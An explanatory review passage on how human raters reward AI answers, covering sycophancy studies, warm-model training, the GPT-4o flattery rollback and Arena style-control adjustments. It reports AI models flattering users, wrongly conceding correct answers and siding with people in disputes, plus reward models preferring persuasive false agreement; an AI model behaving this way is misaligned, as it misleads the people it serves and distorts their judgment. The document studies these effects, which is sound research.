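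Explanations also raised people's confidence or trust in other experiments. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers against a source document accepted more answers and trusted the AI more when they also had an AI-written explanation.

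### When hedging helps

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether hedges help when they are accurate. They kept only the estimates in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" where its probability was low. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a reason to want models that hedge when their confidence is low rather than models that hedge more often. The matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the exam questions, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model.

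Current methods for estimating a model's uncertainty may be too inaccurate to give the same benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw uncertain words shaded red. The group that saw no uncertainty information got 65.7% right. The other three groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, and the differences were not significant.

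The displays changed people's behavior but did not improve accuracy. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, 73% of the time against 67%. Those who saw a score for each step ran fewer web searches and clicked fewer links, perhaps because they felt the scores made checking less necessary. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that accuracy did not improve partly because the uncertainty estimates were overconfident. People who had a search engine but no displays could still somewhat distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, accepting 83% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones.

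Seeing the correct answers seems to help people judge an AI's reliability more than the wording of its answers does. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time from the first trial, and adjusted to how reliable it was once they could see the correct answers. Without that feedback, participants who started out unsure changed their minds in response to the AI 89% of the time, and those who started out confident did so 44% of the time.

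Paying people for accuracy also helps them question AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. Hosking and colleagues' workers earned the same for each pair whether or not they found the errors, and nobody showed them which errors they had missed.

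## Warm and agreeable answers: what people reward and what it costs in accuracy

An answer can also appeal to people through how it treats them. It can be warm, meaning kind and empathetic in tone, flatter them by praising their work or character, or agree with them by endorsing something they believe or have done. A friendly reply often does all three, but warmth alone needn't make an answer less accurate. A model can sympathize with someone about a bad week and still correct their belief that the Earth is flat. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model sacrifices accuracy to agree with or flatter people.

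People notice some of these qualities more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that scores a chatbot separately on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the ratings of the two designs differed by 2.2 standard deviations on uncritical agreement and 1.9 on obsequiousness, but only 0.5 on excitement.

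Agreeing with people can make them trust a chatbot less if it also flatters them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) gave 224 people a chatbot that either complimented them or kept a neutral tone, and that either shifted its position towards theirs or kept its own. Shifting its position increased trust in the neutral chatbot but reduced trust in the complimentary one. Perhaps the compliments made people suspect that the agreement was insincere.

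### Agreement with a user's mistake

Much of the later work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which showed that five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta often gave in to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The companies had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether raters' choices were a cause.

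They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's views. A regression then predicted the workers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum over features of weight × comparison)

The comparison is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores built from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

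All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped. These results are correlations, and they depend on GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 sometimes misjudged which answer was more truthful, some of the apparent effect of agreement could come from accuracy, because users are often right.

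Sharma and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and had a user state each one and ask for a comment. There were three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a correction with an explanation
- a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the user

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing paragraph higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored an explained correction higher than the agreeing paragraph, but it favored the agreeing paragraph 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

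Crowd workers made 1,330 choices between the agreeing paragraphs and the explained corrections, five for each misconception. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because it compares a full paragraph with a single sentence that gives no reasons. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, but the agreeing paragraphs still had an advantage. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection). They also told the model to deceive its readers subtly.

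The crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they were not allowed to look anything up. The experiment therefore tests whether a false argument can fool a bystander, which makes it closer to the experiments with planted errors than to a test of whether people enjoy hearing that they are right.

Sharma and colleagues then had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic replies to each misconception and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. This made the replies more truthful on average. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the picks still failed to correct the user. A perfect judge would have failed only about 25% of the time, because in those cases there was no truthful reply to pick. So in about half of the cases, a truthful reply was available but the reward model picked one that didn't correct the user.

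Some forms of sycophancy also grew while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with this reward model. But other forms didn't, and Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before this training, so raters' choices can't be the only cause.

### When the user is right

Agreeing with the user is often correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an LLM judge grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They looked at HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment, which has ratings from recruited annotators in five countries.

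The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, for example, they preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points.

| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
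| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, raters favored agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that such gaps weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from raters.

Chatbot Arena is the exception, and the only one of the three datasets whose votes come from ordinary users rather than recruited raters. When these users had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, possibly because people like hearing that they are in the right. But the prompts, answers and voters all differ between datasets, and some of these figures may come from little more than 100 pairs, which would give a standard error of roughly 7 points.

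### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how agreeable AI answers affect the people who receive them. They started with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the community had blamed the poster, 11 AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

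In two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four such disputes. Some read a reply in which GPT-4o took the poster's side. Others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to disapprove, using a human commenter's arguments but keeping the original style. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

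The table shows how average ratings differed between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. Both groups rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
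| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval therefore raised people's ratings of the AI by about half a point to one point. For comparison with pairwise votes, a rough calculation from the live chat's quality ratings suggests that a person who got approval would rate the chatbot higher than a person who got disapproval would about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

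Approval had a larger effect on people's views of themselves. Those who received it felt more in the right and were less willing to apologize or change. Cheng and colleagues also had people write to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

Participants may not have realized they were being flattered. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that participants were about as likely to mention objectivity when describing the approving AI as when describing the disapproving one. If they thought the approval was impartial, they weren't knowingly giving up accuracy for comfort. Telling people that an AI is flattering them may not be enough to protect them, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same measures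 of rightness and willingness to make amends and, as its title states, found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the difference in ratings could come from people rewarding approval, punishing disapproval or both. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people often read them as approval. It is also unclear which AI gave better advice in the live chat. The disapproving AI was told to find fault whatever had happened, and some participants had presumably behaved well, so low ratings for it could be fair. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because the Reddit community had blamed the poster in all four, although its verdict is a consensus about manners rather than a fact.

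In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it more often said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

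People often like an AI that takes their side in a personal matter, but this preference may not carry over to ordinary questions. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to be more sycophantic, people chose the rewritten version only about half the time.

### The same advice in a warmer tone

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment also varied warmth. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the same content, adding phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". Participants read either this version or the original, more machine-like one. Each dispute therefore had four replies: warm approval, neutral approval, warm disapproval and neutral disapproval.

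The warmer tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality, trust in the AI's competence, willingness to use it again, how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Approval raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the tone was warm, but this was the only significant effect of tone, and it was barely significant. It fits Sun's finding that compliments can make agreement less trustworthy.

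That is the closest thing here to a counterfactual test of warmth, and it gives no sign that people reward a warm tone in itself. But it could have missed a modest effect. Judging by the margins of error on the other results, the smallest change in quality ratings it could have detected was about a third of a point, which is half the effect of approval. The rewrite also made the replies more casual and intimate, which some people may dislike in an AI.

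Changing the stated source of a reply had a clearer effect. In the second experiment, people read identical text but were told that either a person or an AI had written it. Replies attributed to a person scored 0.64 points higher on quality and 1.09 higher on trust in the adviser's integrity. But the approving replies influenced people's judgments of themselves just as much when attributed to an AI.

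Another difficulty in testing warmth is that even neutral chatbots seem warm. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants gave a chatbot designed to be warm a warmth rating of 5.66 and a neutral one 4.78, which was still above average. Comparing the two shows the effect of a little extra warmth rather than the difference between warmth and coldness. Warmth may also matter more when people are unsure of the facts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research in which warmth nudged people to accept AI answers when uncertainty was high.

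### Models trained to sound warm

A developer may want a friendly model even if raters don't mind whether an answer is warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how making a model warmer affects its accuracy. They took 3,667 ChatGPT answers from conversations that users had donated, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to produce the rewritten answers.

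The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The range given in the abstract is 10 to 30 points, but the increase on plain questions was generally smaller.

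Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than that of the originals. When the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", it was 11 points higher.

The 11-point increase in errors after wrong suggestions isn't all sycophancy, because in the same analysis the warm models also made 6.8 points more errors on questions with no suggestion. Only about 4 of the 11 points are therefore extra errors that appeared when the user suggested a wrong answer.

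Any further training can make a model less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth was responsible for the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rate ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

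The cold models are a good but imperfect control. Cold answers are also more direct and concise than warm ones, and either difference could help accuracy. The researchers also had to train the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate, so training may have changed it less.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the explanation. Its models and controls were both trained on data from ShareGPT, the same collection of donated conversations. It attributes much of the loss to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations, whatever their tone, differed from what the models had learned before. That makes it hard to explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, which trained on the same conversations, didn't get worse, unless cold rewriting somehow made up for the damage. The paper did find that rewarding empathy directly through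 reinforcement learning improved empathy but weakened factual recall.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that a model can lose accuracy when it is trained on answers rewritten to be warmer, even if the rewriting was meant to keep every fact the same. Neither study shows that raters would give up accuracy for warmth. But if raters did favor warm answers, RLHF could have the same side effect even if no rater ever chose a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from human writing that being kind goes with not contradicting people.

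### How user approval shaped GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how such preferences can enter a commercial product. Users' approval influenced the update during training, through a reward signal based on their clicks. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Approval then influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The new version did well in this comparison and on the company's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it. After the rollback, the company said it would block future releases over such concerns even when the user tests looked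 good.

In its first post on the subject, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up right after a conversation can't show whether the advice turned out well. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, too, people gave higher ratings to the AI that left them less willing to repair their relationships.

OpenAI says that the model's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar on 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before a question made the models wrongly agree 7 percentage points more often, without any new training.

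### When warmth is worth rewarding

For someone who is grieving or frightened, a kind answer may be a better answer. Cheng and colleagues' results give this view some support, because the friendlier tone did not make people more convinced that they were right. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* also concludes that warmth is not always helpful or always harmful, and recommends adapting it to what the user needs.

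It can be hard to reward warmth without also rewarding agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM judge score a small model's answers using rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After training, the model wrongly agreed with users 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played these values down. They chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

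Feeling understood isn't always good for people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who had used a sycophantic AI felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people who had used a neutral AI. The study varied sycophancy as a whole, so an AI that was kind but willing to disagree might not have the same effect.

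To find out whether raters trade accuracy for warmth, researchers would need to vary the two separately. They could write four versions of each answer: correct and neutral, correct and warm, wrong and neutral, and wrong and warm. The warm versions would make the same claims as the neutral ones. Raters would choose between the correct neutral answer and a wrong one, which would be neutral for some raters and warm for others. If raters chose the wrong answer 20% of the time when it was neutral and 35% when it was warm, warmth would have reduced how often they chose the correct answer by 15 percentage points.

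The raters would also have to mark any errors they saw, to distinguish those who knowingly chose warmth over accuracy from those who missed the error. Ideally, some raters would hold the mistaken belief themselves, since raters who don't hold it would get no comfort from an answer that agrees with it.

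## Formatting, length and citations in votes already cast

Separating warmth from accuracy would take new answers and new raters. An easier way to study a surface cue is to run a regression on votes people have already cast, to estimate how much the cue adds to an answer's chance of winning. Sharma and colleagues used this method to estimate the weight of agreement in Anthropic's preference data. Existing votes are plentiful, and many come from people asking their own questions. But the estimate is still a correlation, because nobody chose at random which answers would be long or full of lists.

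### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry formula to score each model's overall strength rather than individual answers.

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was better. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how LMSYS, the research group behind the site, tried to remove the influence of presentation with a method it calls style control. The group added four features of the answers to the formula: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text.

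P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + sum over features of weight × difference)

difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The formula is cruder for formatting, because if only one answer has headers, the difference is 1 whether it has one header or ten. LMSYS then normalized the differences so that the features' weights would be comparable.

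To see how the fit separates a model's strength from its style, suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. A writes the longer answer in 800 comparisons and wins 62% of those 800. In the other 200, B writes the longer answer and A wins 50%. Overall A wins 59.6%, so the ordinary formula puts A ahead by 0.39 points, or 68 on the Elo scale.

Style control adds a length term to the model. For simplicity, the length difference here is +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. A's lead plus the length weight must equal 0.49 when A's answer is longer, because sigmoid(0.49) is 62%. A's lead minus the length weight must equal 0 when B's is longer, which gives 50%, so the lead and the weight are both about 0.245. With style control, A is ahead by only 43 Elo points and should win 56% of the time when the two answers are equally long.

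The length weight in this example comes from comparing meetings in which A wrote more than B with meetings in which it wrote less. It measures voters' taste for length only if A's answers were otherwise equally good in both groups. If A writes more when its answers contain more useful information, part of the 0.245 reflects quality, and style control removes credit that A deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

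### Length, lists and the 2024 rankings

LMSYS fitted the formula with different sets of features and got these weights:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win about 51%. These figures assume that the units are standard deviations, as is usual.

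The weight on lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS also controlled for length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length. The weight on length might also shrink if LMSYS controlled for how complete or accurate each answer was, but it had no measure of either.

The next table shows how style control changed the overall rank of five models.

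| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the Claude models rose, which fits the complaint that prompted the analysis. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and on difficult prompts it only went from fourth to third. Style control moved some other models further on those prompts, with Claude 3 Opus rising from 14th to seventh and GPT-4o-mini falling from fourth to 11th.

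These changes in rank look larger than they are, because many models had nearly equal scores (at least four shared 16th place) and a small change in score could move a model several places. It is also hard to say whether the new order is more accurate. People who already thought Claude was underrated will find it more believable, but their agreement isn't independent evidence of its accuracy.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

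Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 was a public test of style control. Meta's announcement gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version that people could download was a different one. Willison missed this distinction at first in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and later corrected the post.

In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, the downloadable version ranked below several models that had been out for some time. A user's post quoted in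 the article put it 32nd.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth when style control adjusted for length and formatting. That drop is much smaller than the gap of about 30 places between the experimental and downloadable versions. Voters may have liked other things about the experimental version, such as its tone, which style control did not yet cover. It may also have been better at conversation in ways that deserve a higher rank. Or the adjustment may have been too small, since it uses one average weight per feature for all models and prompts, and voters may not respond in the average way to a model tuned to please them.

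Scores on tests that don't depend on votes give a rough idea of what the downloadable version could do. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release, on an index built from benchmark results. That is respectable but well below second place. However, the two lists cover different models, and the experimental version may have had different abilities.

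Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting the experimental version's answers in the downloadable version's style, without changing their content, and asking new voters to compare them with the same rivals. If the rewritten answers lost most of their advantage, style was responsible, but if they kept it, the experimental version's content was more useful to people.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the confirmation turns out to be false. But developers can still test several unreleased variants anonymously. If a company releases whichever variant gets the most votes, it is doing best-of-N selection with voters in place of a reward model. This can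 favor an appealing style even when the listed and released models are identical.

### Tone, emojis and the position on the screen

Later in April 2025, the site tested whether voters also respond to tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. LMArena added these labels and the number of emojis to the formula. The weight on length was 0.238, close to the 2024 figure, and the new weights were much smaller:

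- very positive: 0.029
- positive: 0.015
- neutral: −0.026
- negative: −0.043
- very negative: −0.003
- emojis: −0.004

The experimental Maverick and Grok 3 dropped in this ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose. The near-zero weight on emojis suggests that they didn't win votes by themselves, although they often appear in enthusiastic answers.

Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The fitted weights seem far too small to explain this gap, so much of it probably came from differences between the models that wrote in each tone, or from the answers' length and formatting. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, another copy of the same post, attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

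Arena doesn't apply the same style adjustment everywhere. In August 2025 it noticed that style had different effects on answers from models with web search. It went back to the ordinary formula as the default on the leaderboard for those models while it studied the difference, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 it added two terms for votes collected partway through ordinary chats. One corrects for a tendency to choose the model on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

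The term for screen position is easier to interpret than the one for length. If the site places models on the left or right at random, as it presumably does, answers on the two sides are equally good on average, so any extra preference for the left can only come from its position. An answer's length, however, is related to its content, so a preference for longer answers could also reflect what they say.

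### Citations in answers for scientists

AI research assistants cite sources, and readers may reward an answer for looking well referenced without checking the references. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked for such effects in two collections of votes. In SciArena, 102 researchers made 12,249 comparisons of answers by 23 models to scientific questions. In ResearchQA, 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise made 169 comparisons, all between the same two models. Raters in both could look at the cited sources.

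Hou and colleagues fitted a formula related to Bradley-Terry. For SciArena, they let a feature's weight vary with the subject, the type of question and the pair of models. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over its rival on one feature grew by one standard deviation, with the other features held fixed.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
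|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | not significant |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

Raters in both datasets favored answers with more diverse citations but fewer of them. Diversity here is the Shannon index, which is higher when an answer draws evenly on many sources:

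diversity = −(sum over sources of share × log₂ share)

For example, eight citations divided equally among four sources score 2. If five of the eight go to one source and one to each of the other three, the score is 1.55.

Under this definition, an answer that gains citations while its diversity and length stay the same is mostly citing the same sources again. The negative weight on citation count may therefore mean that raters dislike repeated citations that clutter the text, rather than seeing many sources. A developer who cut the number of sources because of this result could make answers less popular.

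Length had no significant effect on votes in SciArena, even though most other studies of votes find that longer answers do better, but it had a very large effect in ResearchQA. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the raters, the way the votes were collected and the models compared may all have contributed. The ResearchQA figure comes from only 169 comparisons between two models, so it is a poor basis for general claims. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that there is a single human preference for length that could be measured once and subtracted from the results in every dataset.

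Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs, without being able to open the sources. On SciArena, all four favored diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. They differed on the number of citations. Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge answers, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points and Llama penalized them by 2.1, while the effects for Gemma and Qwen weren't significant. Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers, but Skywork hardly did. Replacing human raters with an LLM judge can therefore change which styles are rewarded, and the change depends on the judge.

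In a small experiment, the researchers then altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. The judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 6 to 20 points when the references had future publication years, wrong past years or titles with scrambled words. It fell by only 2 to 4 points when the web addresses no longer matched the titles, and that drop was significant for only two judges. For all four judges, wrong past years reduced preference more than future years did, even though a future year is an obvious error.

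Because only the references changed, they must have caused these drops. The regression on SciArena found no significant effect of citation age on any judge. The two results don't conflict, since the datasets differ and a wrong year isn't the same as an old source. But about 80% of SciArena's citations were to work published after 2019, so the votes contained little information on how judges treat much older references, whereas an experimenter can create such cases.

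### What people say they value and what they rate highly

A developer could also ask people what they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared people's stated priorities with their ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first said how important it was that an AI model be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on, and then talked to chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

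Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to capture the qualities in the survey, such as relevance to the prompt as a measure of helpfulness. The other five were things the survey hadn't asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or validation, and language typical of refusals. Their regression was:

rating = average for the conversation + model effect + position effect + sum over features of weight × amount

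With an average included for each conversation, the weights come from comparing one person's ratings of answers to the same message, so a generous rater or an easy question can't distort them.

Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.6 more points. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusal language lowered the rating by 2.1. The model and position effects explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven measures of stated qualities raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all 12 raised it to 25.6%. The five features nobody had asked about therefore predicted ratings at least as well as the seven measures of what people said they valued.

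But some of those measures were crude. Chen and colleagues estimated how factual and informative an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalized words. This count was almost unrelated to how factual and informative participants thought their chosen answers were, whereas length was somewhat related. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, so a longer one often had room for something useful. Length may have predicted ratings partly because it measured informativeness better than the count did.

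Later in each conversation, participants rated two answers by the same model. These pairs are closer to counterfactual pairs, because two answers from one model usually have more in common than answers from different models. The weight on length fell to 1.8 points, a third of its earlier value. Differences between models may have inflated the first estimate. But the weight on relevance fell by a similar proportion, from 3.7 to 1.1, and the penalty for refusal language also shrank, so participants may just have seen less difference between the two answers.

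Participants who said a quality was especially important to them gave higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality, but on average they didn't give more weight to the text measure of it. Participants' rankings of abstract qualities also did not predict how much weight they gave length, whereas those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would do better to ask about length than about helpfulness.

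### Why raters' explanations are not enough

PRISM's participants rated their reasons for choosing an answer, and these closely followed how well they thought the answer had done on the same quality. For example, someone who called an answer helpful tended to give helpfulness as the reason for choosing it. The reasons were only weakly related to length, lists or the other measured features. Length may still have affected the choices, because a rater can sincerely report that an answer seemed helpful without knowing that its length made it seem so.

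People can also explain choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 people doing a typical rating task. Each participant chose between two short AI answers 20 times and explained half of the choices on a separate page. On four of those pages, the website presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

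In one case, a participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The website then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this second answer for providing "specific and accurate information".

The 91% failure rate probably overstates how unaware people were. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant mentioned it in their explanation, which leaves out anyone who suspected a glitch and carried on. Some participants described their original choice rather than the answer on the screen, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Many choices were also close. Participants agreed with the preferences recorded in the original dataset only 56% of the time, and people easily lose track of a choice between two similar answers.

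The study shows that a rater can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the vote, which makes written reasons poor evidence about surface cues. It doesn't show that people's votes are arbitrary. Wu found no difference in length or timing between explanations of swapped answers and explanations of real choices, so a developer couldn't have used either measure to filter out the explanations of swapped answers.

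Unreliable votes can also make a reward model depend more on length. Wu trained reward models on data with some of the recorded choices reversed at random. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original data to 0.29 when 30% of the choices were reversed. Random reversals weaken the evidence about qualities other than length, even though they don't favor long answers.

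Some raters are also inconsistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, and the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. A regression on all the votes averages these raters' answers with everyone else's.

### When an experiment is needed

Whether a regression is good enough depends on how the result will be used. A developer who only wants to predict votes can use the weight on length without knowing the reason for it. So can a researcher looking for cues worth testing, although the regression covers only features that someone thought to measure. Other methods search votes for features that nobody has named.

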